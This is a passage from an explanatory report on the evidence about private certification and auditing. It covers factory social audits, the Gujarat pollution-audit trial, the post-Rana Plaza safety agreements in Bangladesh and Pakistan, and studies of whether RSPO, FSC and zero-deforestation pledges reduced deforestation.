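Short and colleagues had much more evidence, and it was less selective. One of the world's biggest social auditing firms gave them its records on condition of anonymity. They analyzed 16,795 audits conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Most of the audits were of factories making clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

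Auditors might report few violations because a factory is good. Short and colleagues therefore compared different audits of the same factory and allowed for changes over time. The firm said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so a factory's condition shouldn't have determined who inspected it.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
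| The supplier or an agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra training course the best-trained member had taken | 2% more |
| Unannounced visit | about 3% more, not statistically significant |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look for the same problems as last time, or grow too friendly with managers. Auditors also told them that the workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to other women.

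These effects are small, even in combination. In the study's model the percentages multiply, so an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 17 percent fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer:

0.96 × 0.92 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.83.

That is about one violation in an average audit. A difference of one violation may determine whether auditors report a locked exit, but it is far too small to explain how Ali Enterprises got its certificate.

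The study may understate the problem because it compares auditors only with each other. Nobody independently checked conditions at the factories. If a factory's false books fool every audit team, the teams will report the same number of violations, and the study won't detect the failure. This may also explain the weak result for unannounced visits.

The other reason is that buyers in this sample nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Factories might have chosen their own auditor only in the 751 audits that followed an outside scheme's protocol. The 8 percent figure therefore mostly measures what happens when a supplier pays for an audit that its customer ordered. A factory that can also pick its auditor, as is usual for SA8000, has much more influence over the auditor.

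The records also show reported violations falling with repeated visits, with 2.8 fewer at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Factories may have been fixing problems or learning what auditors look for, but counts of reported violations don't show which.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Duflo and colleagues had an independent measure of the truth, which the factory data lacked. Their trial in the Indian state of Gujarat concerned pollution, which inspectors can measure again a few days later. It covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

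Gujarat already barred auditing firms from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their license. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and competition had pushed the average price of an audit down to about 24,000 rupees, or $480. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

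For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, used the new system of assigned auditors, central payment and surprise re-checks. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit, and engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

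Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of all pollution readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. Because the firms were the same, this is strong evidence that the incentives made the difference.

The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of plants outside it. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.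 Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors. Gujarat's old rules already required plants to rotate between audit firms, but a plant could choose another lenient one, so rotation probably does little unless someone other than the plant chooses the auditor.

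A voluntary scheme could copy most of this by collecting fees from factories, assigning the auditors and paying for surprise re-checks, but it would lack the force of law. A Gujarat court had made the audits compulsory in 1996, and a plant that refused one risked closure. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution in a place where a plant could be shut down over a bad report. In a clothing supply chain, the equivalent threat is losing orders, and only the buyer can withdraw them. Loblaw was still buying from New Wave after 30 reported violations.

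## Did the safety agreements signed after Rana Plaza make garment factories safer?

After the collapse, more than 200 clothing companies promised to stop buying from factories that left known dangers unrepaired. A group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions. A group of North American companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Factories under the two agreements have since repaired most of the hazards that inspectors found. It is much harder to tell how many injuries the repairs prevented, or whether it mattered that the Accord was legally binding.

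### The Accord and the Alliance

Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman (2020), in *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?*, describe who took part in each agreement. Brands, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord, with four labor rights groups as witnesses. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, provided a neutral chair. No union signed the Alliance's agreement, though some local unions and a large Bangladeshi charity advised it. That makes the Alliance closer to industry self-regulation than to a multistakeholder initiative. According to Boudreau, several US retailers refused to join the Accord because it included unions and exposed buyers to binding arbitration.

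| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over 200, from about 20 countries | 29, mostly North American |
| Inspections | Check against the building code, then a repair plan with deadlines | The same |
| Published results | Repair progress at each named factory | The same |
| Money for repairs | Brands must pay prices that let suppliers afford them | Loans from some members |
| Factory that won't make repairs | All signatories must stop buying | All members must stop buying |
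| Brand that breaks its promises | Unions can take it to arbitration | Unions have no such right |

The two agreements had similar written rules for factories. They differed mainly in what happened to a brand that didn't meet its obligations.

In 2016, the unions used their right to arbitration to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and to help them afford the work. Both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled on the merits. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are secret. In the second, a month later, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went toward repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each. Because neither brand was named publicly, the cases showed other companies that breaking the agreement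 carried a financial risk but not a reputational one.

### What the factories repaired

These inspections covered the building itself, its wiring and its fire protection, unlike most social audits before the collapse. A repair counts as verified only after an engineer returns to check it.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, when its repair plans were 90 percent complete, according to the Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. The Accord had to leave Bangladesh after a court battle over its right to stay. In June 2020 it handed its inspections to the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, which local manufacturers run with brands and unions. The council's *Safety Remediation Progress* reported in April 2023 that 91 percent of the problems found in initial inspections had been fixed.

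The latest rate is lower, but the RMG Sustainability Council changed how it calculates these rates in January 2026, so the drop doesn't mean that factories have become more dangerous. According to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), engineers had found 156,325 problems at 1,773 factories by June 30, 2026, and had verified repairs for 81 percent of them. Factories reported fixing another 7 percent that engineers had yet to check. The remaining 12 percent is about 19,000 problems, or roughly 11 per factory.

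Some of these problems are recent. Nearly two-fifths of the total were found after the initial inspections, as one would expect in buildings where people keep adding machines and blocking aisles. But some of the original work was very slow. In April 2023, ten years after the collapse, about a tenth of the covered factories still had no approved design for a fire alarm system. This doesn't show in a simple percentage, which counts a missing alarm the same as a minor wiring fault.

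The best way to judge how much of this would have happened anyway is to look at factories that supplied neither group and came under a government inspection program instead. They had the same building code and government, but Kabeer and colleagues report that the program seems to have made little progress. Those factories may have been poorer or had less demanding customers, so the difference isn't a precise measure of the agreements' effect. Still, it seems unlikely that owners who had left these hazards unrepaired for years would have made more than 120,000 verified repairs without pressure from their buyers.

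The benefits did not extend beyond the factories in the two programs. The Alliance suspended 179 factories, which could no longer sell to its members but could look for other customers. If they found some, their workers stayed in the same unsafe buildings, which is a form of leakage. The Financial Express also counts 800 to 1,000 factories that no program ever inspected.

Deaths would be the most direct measure of safety, and no garment factory disaster in Bangladesh has come close to Rana Plaza's death toll since. But disasters on that scale were always rare. The export industry began in the late 1970s and had one in about 35 years. At that rate, the chance of 13 years without another is

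e^(−13/35) ≈ 69 percent,

even if nobody had repaired anything. Smaller accidents continue. In September 2026 a gas cylinder exploded at a textile factory near Dhaka and killed at least nine people, as Singsit (2026), in *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh*, reported.

### A randomized trial inside the Alliance

Boudreau's trial is the strongest evidence that pressure from buyers made factories safer, but it tested only one part of the Alliance's work. Since 2013, Bangladesh had required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but most of the committees in the trial existed only on paper or had barely started work. The Alliance gave committee members two days of training, approved a plan of required activities, and monitored each committee for six months. Factories that repeatedly failed to send proof of these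 activities risked suspension.

Of the 84 factories, 41 went through this program first and the other 43 waited. Boudreau combined many measures into indexes and found that after three to four months the program had raised compliance with the committee law by 0.22 standard deviations. At the second visit, 56 percent of committees in the program had done a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of committees in the other factories.

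Safety indicators improved by 0.14 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the statistical controls. Most of the improvement was in spot checks on the factory floor, where more workers were using machine guards and protective equipment. The committees had no detectable effect on building repairs, which often needed large investments. At the 62 factories with usable records, visits to the medical clinic fell by about 16 percent, or from about 12 a day to 10 in a factory of average size, though the estimate is imprecise. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, perhaps because workers became more willing to report minor ones.

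Boudreau found no significant effect on wages or employment. She estimated that total wages fell by about 1.5 percent and jobs by 1 percent, both well within the margin of error. But the trial can't rule out a fall in total wages of about 7 percent. Safety committees are also cheap, so the trial doesn't show what happens to jobs when a factory has to strengthen its columns.

The gains were concentrated in factories that were already well managed. The others didn't improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A buyer's threat may not be enough if managers don't know how to run a committee or get workers to speak openly to them. But well-managed factories also differed in other ways, and Boudreau treats this result as a lead for further research.

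The trial also found errors in the Alliance's records, a problem familiar from social audits. At 13 of the 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, the Alliance had recorded a risk assessment that the committee had never done. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record. Several months after the intensive monitoring ended, factories still complied better with the law, but their lead in safety was no longer statistically significant.

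### Wages, jobs and contracts across the industry

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2019) examines how the whole garment industry changed after 2013, using labor force surveys from 2003 to 2016. It compares garment workers with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of workers in other industries whose pay and conditions had followed a similar path before the collapse.

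Working conditions in the garment industry, including health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations relative to this group, according to the economists' summary for VoxEU. Women's wages rose by 20 percent at first, but by 2016 they were 25 percent lower than the comparison predicted. By then, women also worked 3.4 more hours a week and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. Men's wages barely changed, though their hours rose too. Factories may have recovered the cost of better conditions from the workers with the fewest other options. If so, the Accord's promise of prices high enough to pay for safety wasn't working.

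Another study, *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, also used a synthetic control. It estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3 percent fewer garment workers by 2017, than it would have had without the disaster and the response to it. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that favors free markets, promotes the study as a challenge to anti-sweatshop campaigns, which is a good reason to check what the numbers include. They are shortfalls against an estimated path, so employment could have grown and still fallen short. Some of the missing factories may be small, dangerous subcontractors that buyers had good reason to drop, although the people who worked there still needed jobs.

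Neither study can isolate the effect of the Accord, because too much else changed at the same time. Parliament amended the labor law in July 2013. In December the government raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77 percent. Buyers became warier of subcontractors, and both the Alliance and the government began their own inspections. A comparison between the garment industry and anything outside it therefore measures

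Accord + Alliance + minimum wage + new law + less subcontracting + anything else that affected only garments.

The minimum wage is a plausible cause of both the early rise in women's pay and some of the lost jobs. Bossavie and colleagues say they are estimating the net effect of all these changes.

Comparing factories within the industry removes some of this problem, since the minimum wage applied to all of them. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared 179 firms in the two programs with 143 outside them. Using difference-in-differences, it found that the programs raised labor productivity but had no significant effect on profits or access to markets. This is mildly reassuring for factory owners who feared the programs would put them out of business. But performance may already have been changing differently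 at firms that sold to large Western brands, and a higher minimum wage may hurt a small firm more than a large one. The study also treats the Accord and the Alliance as a single program, so it can't show which features of either one mattered.

### Did it matter that the Accord was binding?

The Accord's repairs show that brands can get dangerous buildings fixed, which social audits had failed to do for years. Supporters often cite the Accord as proof that binding agreements work where voluntary codes fail, but it also brought in engineers, published each factory's progress, gave unions a say, and made the brands act together. The Alliance did most of this without letting unions take its members to arbitration, and its factories also completed about 90 percent of their repairs.

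The two agreements most likely had similar results because under either one, factories risked losing many customers at once. Before the collapse, a factory that ignored one buyer's complaints could keep selling to the rest, and usually to the complaining buyer as well. A factory that the Alliance suspended lost all 29 members as customers. Suspension was a real risk. Three of the four factories that dropped out of Boudreau's trial did so because the Alliance had suspended them for slow building repairs.

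However, the Alliance's record doesn't clearly show what a nonbinding agreement achieves on its own. Some factories supplied members of both groups, so pressure from the Accord may have raised the Alliance's repair rate. The Alliance's members also knew that campaigners would compare them with the Accord, and they might have done less without a stricter rival. The US retailers refused to accept arbitration, which suggests that they expected it to constrain them.

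Arbitration may matter more for keeping brands committed after public attention fades. When the Alliance closed, 22 of its 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon. Companies that sign the Accord can't simply stop paying or ignore the rules partway through a term, but signing is voluntary, and they can decline to sign the next agreement.

The handover in Bangladesh complicated enforcement further. The Daily Star has pointed out that the Council can't legally force brands to drop a factory that is making no progress. The brands still owe that duty to the unions under the International Accord, which replaced the earlier agreement in 2021. Enforcement therefore depends on the unions acting on what the Council's engineers find.

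### The extension to Pakistan

By September 2026, 300 companies had signed the International Accord, more than had joined any earlier version (International Accord, 2026). They buy from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ 3.4 million workers. The current agreement began in 2023 with a three-year term and renews automatically for three more years.

The program in Pakistan also began in 2023, more than ten years after the fire at Ali Enterprises. Brands and unions renewed it for January 2026 through the end of 2029. More than 100 companies had signed again by February, and others were still getting internal approval, according to the International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* (2026).

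Repairs in Pakistan are at a much earlier stage than in Bangladesh. The program covered about 550 factories, according to The News International's *129 global brands and retailers have joined Pakistan Accord*. The International Accord's *Pakistan Accord Supplier Briefing 10* reports that just over 80 factories had a preliminary schedule of repair costs by August 2026. These schedules are meant to help factories and brands plan how to pay for the work.

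Some people in Pakistan object to foreign companies and unions having this much power over local industry. Naqvi (2026), in *Who Controls Pakistan's Factories?*, cites minutes from September 2025 showing that the Accord's governing committee planned to discuss taking complaints about more than health and safety. He asks who authorized a private body to decide such matters when its decisions can make a factory lose its export customers. The parties renewed the agreement in its existing form, so the program still passes other complaints to the brands. But his question about accountability applies to any scheme strong enough to put a factory out of business.

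Workers have the opposite complaint, that the protection is too narrow. The Accord announced in 2025 that it would treat heat as a safety risk, but its rules on heat were still under review in October 2026. That month, *Pakistan's factory workers swelter in extreme heat* (Milko, 2026) reported on interviews with more than a dozen workers in Karachi. One woman had collapsed while sewing clothes for brands such as Zara, whose owner has signed the Accord. All the workers had seen co-workers faint. Only one worked in a factory with a ventilation system, and that worker said managers turned it on only when auditors came.

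## Has forest and palm oil certification reduced deforestation?

Most evidence on factory labor audits comes from the auditors themselves, because factory conditions have to be checked from inside. Satellites record cleared land independently of auditors, so researchers can test two of the best-known certification schemes, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) for wood and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). The main study of RSPO in Indonesia found that certification reduced deforestation on certified plantations by a third. But this saved only about 21 square kilometers of forest by 2015, because companies had mostly certified land they had already cleared.

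### How the two schemes certify land

Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organizations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a global forest treaty. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so companies can't change the rules on their own. FSC allows logging under ten principles that cover matters such as workers' rights, relations with local people and harvest planning. If certified wood sells for more or reaches more buyers, owners have a reason to keep their forest instead of turning it into farmland.

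The conservation group WWF and several palm oil companies set up RSPO in 2004. Its members now include growers, traders, retailers, banks and nonprofits. Oil palms replace a forest entirely, so the most important rules concern where a company may plant them. Since November 2005, growers who want a certificate have had to leave alone primary (mature natural) forest and areas of "high conservation value", such as the habitat of endangered species.

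For many years these rules left large gaps. Growers could clear other forest that loggers had already thinned and plant small areas of peat, a waterlogged soil that releases large amounts of carbon once drained. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) attributes the gaps to a compromise between companies and civil society groups when RSPO revised its standard in 2013.

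Both schemes rely on private auditing firms paid by the companies they inspect, as with many social audits. Both require yearly audits. An FSC certificate lasts five years. RSPO certifies each palm oil mill together with the company land that supplies it. When auditors find a serious breach, they set a deadline for fixing it. If the company misses the deadline, they can suspend its certificate, which stops it from selling its products as certified. RSPO can also suspend members after a complaint.

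Certified wood and palm oil then pass through many other companies, and each one that wants to sell them as certified needs its own audit of how it tracks them, known as chain-of-custody certification. RSPO's "mass balance" option lets a refinery mix certified and uncertified oil, as long as it sells no more oil as certified than it bought as certified. A bar of soap with the RSPO label may therefore contain oil from an uncertified plantation.

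Buyers took 16.2 million tonnes of certified palm oil in 2025, or 20 percent of the world's supply, according to RSPO's *Certified sustainable palm oil market share signals potential* (2026). RSPO had already certified about the same share in 2017.

### What satellites can measure

Researchers have used images from American Landsat satellites to map yearly tree loss since 2001, in squares about 30 meters wide. To test whether certification reduced deforestation, they also need to know each plantation's boundaries. RSPO publishes audit reports with maps of certified plantations, which is more than most growers disclose.

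Satellites detect tree loss but not its cause, and a rubber plantation can look like natural forest from above. Carlson and colleagues therefore removed known plantations and counted land as forest only if tree canopy covered more than 90 percent of it in 2000. When they lowered this cutoff to 60 or 30 percent, they no longer detected a significant effect of certification. That could mean certification protects only dense forest, which the rules emphasized at the time, or that the looser definitions count orchards and regrowth as forest.

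Tree loss is easy to misinterpret, as a recent dispute over Malaysian plantations shows. Zachlod and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable palm oil certification inadvertently affects production efficiency in Malaysia*, found thinner canopy on certified plantations and concluded that certification had made them less productive. A reanalysis, *Sustainable Palm Oil Certification Has No Detectable Impacts on Plantation Production Efficiency* (2025), pointed out that growers routinely cut down old palms and replant, which had temporarily removed the canopy from 32.7 percent of the certified area between 2018 and 2023.

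Satellites also can't show whether a company broke the rules, because RSPO doesn't make growers publish maps of their high conservation value areas. Carlson and colleagues could measure how much forest certified companies cleared, but not how much of that clearing RSPO allowed.

### How a one-third cut saved 21 square kilometers

The data covered 2,331 oil palm plantations in Indonesia, totaling about 188,000 square kilometers. Only 163 were certified. The certified plantations were older and had much less forest than the rest, so simply comparing the two groups would not have shown whether certification reduced deforestation.

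To deal with this, Carlson and colleagues first estimated each plantation's probability of becoming certified from features such as its past deforestation, and matched certified plantations with uncertified ones in the same region that had a similar probability. They then applied a form of difference-in-differences to deforestation from 2001 to 2015. They counted a plantation as certified from when its owner announced plans to seek a certificate, on average ten months before getting it.

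Certified plantations lost 6.6 percent of their remaining forest a year. Without certification, they would have lost an estimated 9.8 percent:

(9.8 − 6.6) ÷ 9.8 ≈ 33 percent.

Most of the effect came from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where certification reduced deforestation by 40 percent. On Sumatra, where certified plantations had even less forest to lose, the effect wasn't statistically significant.

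The study detected no effect on the clearing of peat forest, though it had too few cases to rule one out. Certified plantations had fewer fires than uncertified ones, but this difference appeared years before certification, so certification can't have been its original cause.

The figures for forest area show why the one-third cut achieved so little.

| | Certified plantations | Uncertified plantations |
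|---|---|---|
| Forest in 2000 | 1,988 km² (12% of their area) | 61,383 km² (36%) |
| Lost by 2015 | 1,657 km² (84% of the forest) | 23,428 km² (38%) |
| Left in 2015 | 330 km² | about 38,000 km² |

About 97 percent of the clearing on certified plantations happened before their owners sought a certificate. After that, the plantations lost 91 square kilometers, and Carlson and colleagues estimate that they would have lost another 21 without certification. Even a scheme that stopped all clearing on the day a company applied would therefore have saved only about

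91 + 21 = 112 square kilometers,

or 0.3 percent of the forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations in 2015. The actual saving of 21 square kilometers is a tenth of the home range of a Bornean elephant, as Heilmayr told Cohen (2017), in *Conserving the Forests*.

Cutting deforestation on uncertified plantations by a third would have saved about 7,700 square kilometers of forest. Nobody knows whether certification would work as well there, since owners with a lot of forest have much more to gain from clearing it.

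### Why companies certified land with so little forest

Some of the reasons were innocent. RSPO certifies only plantations with a working mill, and a mill needs a large area of mature palms to supply it. Companies also tended to certify their plantations in the order they planted them. The average certified plantation dated from 1993, and by March 2017 RSPO had certified none whose development began after 2008.

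Forested land would have stayed out of the scheme for other reasons, however long the scheme lasted. Companies that had cleared forest after 2005 without the required assessment faced extra costs and might have to pay compensation. Indonesian law also requires companies to use all the farmable land they lease, including forest, so a company that kept its forest could be breaking the law. The easiest way to satisfy both RSPO and the government was to not lease forest.

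More worryingly, companies may have cleared forest early because they expected certification to stop them later. Carlson and colleagues' main estimate can't detect this, because it matches plantations on their deforestation up to 2008, the year before the first Indonesian certificate. If a company rushed to clear land in 2006, the method treats that clearing as a pre-existing difference rather than an effect of certification.

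As a check, the researchers matched plantations by their deforestation up to 2003 only, before RSPO existed. With this matching, four to eight years before certification, deforestation was 36 percent higher on the plantations that later gained certificates than on similar ones. After certification it was 20 percent lower, but that reduction was not statistically significant.

Forest loss may have peaked early simply because companies finish planting before they apply for certification. But certified plantations lost about 1,600 square kilometers of forest before they were certified. If the prospect of certification caused just over 1 percent of that loss, it would cancel out the estimated reduction in deforestation from certification.

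### Effects beyond the certified land

Certification can also affect forest outside the certified land. In *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020) looked for such effects in Kalimantan. They took points every 2 kilometers across the region and calculated, for each forested point, what share of nearby mill capacity was certified and how much of the landowner's other property was certified. Then they tested whether forest with more certification around it was more likely to disappear.

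The effect of these spillovers depended on how the government had zoned the land. By 2016, they had saved an estimated 49 square kilometers of forest in the official forest estate, where growing oil palm is mostly illegal, but had caused the loss of an estimated 46 square kilometers on land zoned for uses such as farming. This is most likely because certified mills began asking suppliers to prove that their fruit was legal, so small farmers moved their clearing from illegal to legal land.

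Certification directly saved 28 square kilometers of forest on certified plantations. The total effect, including spillovers, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the highest estimate was less than 2 percent of the forest that Kalimantan's oil palm plantations lost from 2009.

The latest review of the evidence, *Environmental and socioeconomic effects of Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil certification* (Sibhatu and Qaim, 2026), relies heavily on this result. Sibhatu and Qaim found 53 studies, of which only 19 had a comparison group and controlled for other differences. They report that leakage to uncertified land largely offsets the savings on certified land. That claim is stronger than the Kalimantan evidence supports, because the harmful and helpful spillovers there were about the same size, so their net effect on the direct saving was roughly zero, though the margin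 of error is wide.

Sibhatu and Qaim also combined the three most rigorous estimates of certification's effect on deforestation. On average, certification lowered the odds of deforestation by 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 28 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. They think this suggests that RSPO doesn't reduce overall deforestation, but these numbers fit a small reduction at least as well as no reduction.

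The review's most favorable environmental result is for greenhouse gases. Four estimates combined put emissions per tonne 34 percent lower for certified palm oil than for uncertified. But three of the four come from two closely related studies, and they compare certified with uncertified production without showing whether certification caused the difference. Certified estates get more oil from each hectare and use less peat, and many may have done so before they were certified.

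Results for fire and wildlife are weaker. Three of the four rigorous studies of fire in the review found no significant effect. The fourth found fewer fires on certified land, but mainly in wet years and away from peat, when and where fires are least likely to spread. Orangutans in Kalimantan were no more common on certified plantations than on comparable uncertified ones. There is less evidence from other regions, but McGill University's *Palm oil plantations and deforestation in Guatemala* reported that certified plantations and mills were contributing to deforestation in that country, even in protected areas.

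### Does FSC certification keep forests standing?

Loggers in a well-run tropical forest remove only some of the large trees, so a certified forest should lose little of its cover. This makes FSC's effect on deforestation hard to measure. Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, studied ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia and found deforestation below 0.25 percent a year in nearly all of them. At that rate, a forest of 1,000 square kilometers would lose at most 2.5 square kilometers a year, and halving that loss would be a small change to detect by satellite.

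Rana and Sills had only ten forests and even fewer owners, too few to rely on averages, so they compared each forest with a synthetic control built from uncertified forests. Economists used the same method to study Bangladesh's garment industry. To see whether a gap between a forest and its control could be chance, Rana and Sills ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis on forests that were never certified. If many of those show an equally large gap, the original gap is weak evidence that certification had an effect.

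Certified forests lost less tree cover than their controls in most years, but the differences were rarely statistically significant. Only three forests had well-matched controls. In those, deforestation was lower in the first year after certification and in 2012, the last year of data. The effects were significant in Brazil and Indonesia but not in Gabon.

In Brazil, Rana and Sills also looked separately at small clearings, which are more likely to come from logging, and large ones, which are more likely to be new farmland. Certification consistently reduced the small clearings but had no consistent effect on the large ones. This makes sense, because FSC requires careful logging but can't stop a neighbor from clearing the forest for cattle.

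*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no significant effect of certification on forest loss in Mexico. It compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones before and after certification, allowing for differences in permits, geography and local conditions.

Results from the Congo Basin seem much better. Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*, matched 25 certified logging concessions in the region with similar ones that had no approved management plan. A plan sets out which areas the company will log each year and which it will leave alone. The certified concessions lost 48 percent less forest between 2000 and 2010, or 514 hectares less each, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

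But this comparison is weak evidence about FSC's effect, because the law already required a management plan and every certified concession had one. Concessions whose plans the government had approved by 2005, certified or not, had 74 percent less deforestation than those without a plan. Tritsch and colleagues found no significant difference in deforestation between certified concessions and those with only a plan.

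The timing is also a problem, because at least half of the study period came before 2005, when FSC issued its first certificates in the region. The certified companies may have had better plans, or more interest in managing their forests, before they were certified.

*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) used village data from Kalimantan to compare FSC-certified logging concessions with uncertified ones. It estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification also reduced air pollution, but it had no significant effect on fires and increased the area of holes inside the forest by an average of 4 square kilometers. Rana and Sills found the opposite of that last result for small clearings in Brazil.

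A later study had more positive results. According to FSC, it found that certification made deforestation less likely on private land set aside for sustainable forestry in the Brazilian Amazon states of Pará and Rondônia. The study suggested that certification can help most where government is weak and the pressure to clear forest is high.

That pattern could explain some of the disagreement between studies. If the law already restrains loggers and settlers, or nobody wants the land for farming, a certificate has little deforestation to prevent. If the threat comes mainly from outsiders, a logging company may be able to prevent some of it by closing old roads and guarding its land, but it has less control over the outcome. Results also depend on method. FSC concessions do better than concessions with no management plan, but about the same as those that have one. Estimates also differ depending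 on whether a satellite map counts every felled tree as deforestation or only new farms.

Larger samples don't necessarily solve these problems. FSC has promoted a 2025 study by Boubacar and Sissoko that linked certification to greater forest cover, especially in lower-middle-income countries, using data from 70 countries between 2000 and 2021. But a country where certification is spreading may also be enforcing its forest laws better or planting more trees. Comparing neighboring forests separates these effects better than comparing national totals does.

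Forest cover is also a poor measure of whether FSC certification protects wildlife, one of its main possible benefits. Hunters can use logging roads to reach and kill elephants even where the trees remain. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts et al., 2024) analyzed 1.3 million camera-trap photos from 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. The cameras recorded more mammals in certified concessions than in uncertified ones, and the difference was greatest for large and threatened species such as forest elephants and gorillas.

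Certified companies there close old roads and restrict hunting, so a real effect is plausible. But the cameras didn't record how many animals lived in each concession before certification, and companies may have sought certificates for forests where wildlife was already doing better.

More than thirty years after FSC began, there is still surprisingly little good evidence on whether certification reduces deforestation. The evaluation unit of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, searched for rigorous studies of certification and of reforms to land rights. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) reports average effects for the land rights reforms, but describes the certification studies one by one because they were too few and too different from each other to average.

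### Stricter rules and zero-deforestation pledges

The RSPO tightened its standard in November 2018. Growers must now protect forests that store a lot of carbon, including many that loggers have already thinned, and certified mills must check that the fruit they buy from outside suppliers is legal. These changes address two weaknesses that the satellite studies found, but the studies' data end in 2015 and 2016, so they can't show whether the new rules work.

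Another revision took effect in November 2025. In 2023 the European Union adopted a law against importing palm oil grown on land deforested after 2020, but it has repeatedly delayed enforcement. The environmental group EIA UK (2025) notes that the European Commission will let companies use certificates to help show that they comply, but not in place of their own checks.

The best evidence from the years after 2018 concerns company pledges made outside RSPO. By 2020, companies with about 83 percent of the palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia had pledged to avoid oil from newly deforested land. These pledges covered all of a company's suppliers, not just the plantations it chose to certify.

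Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector*, traced plantations to the owners of the mills next in their supply chain. They then compared plantations whose mill owner had made a pledge with those whose mill owner hadn't.

| Forest cleared per year | 2001–2012, before companies acted on pledges | 2018–2020, with pledges in force |
|---|---|---|
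| Mill owner had a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% |
| Mill owner had no pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% |

Companies with pledges largely kept them, and deforestation for oil palm on their suppliers' land fell by more than 90 percent. But it fell almost as much where there was no pledge. The difference, about 0.1 percentage points a year, was not statistically significant. A company could truthfully report nearly eliminating deforestation from its supply chain even if its pledge had no effect.

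Stigler and colleagues suggest reasons why both groups stopped clearing at the same time. By 2012, forest covered only about a tenth of the average plantation in either group. Low palm oil prices between 2018 and 2020 made new planting less profitable. The government had also restricted new plantations and the clearing of deep peat.

The study could have missed a real effect of the pledges. The margin of error on its main estimate is about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, more than twice the deforestation rate that remained, so a pledge that saved a further 1 percent of the forest each year could have gone undetected. Also, because most refiners had made pledges, growers without one may have stopped clearing to avoid losing customers. The pledges would then have helped protect forest in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal this effect.

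A better test will come if high palm oil prices or weaker forest laws make clearing attractive again. Stigler and colleagues argue that companies should keep their pledges because a promise that costs little when prices are low could still protect forest when they rise.

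## Did the soy traders' agreement protect the Amazon?

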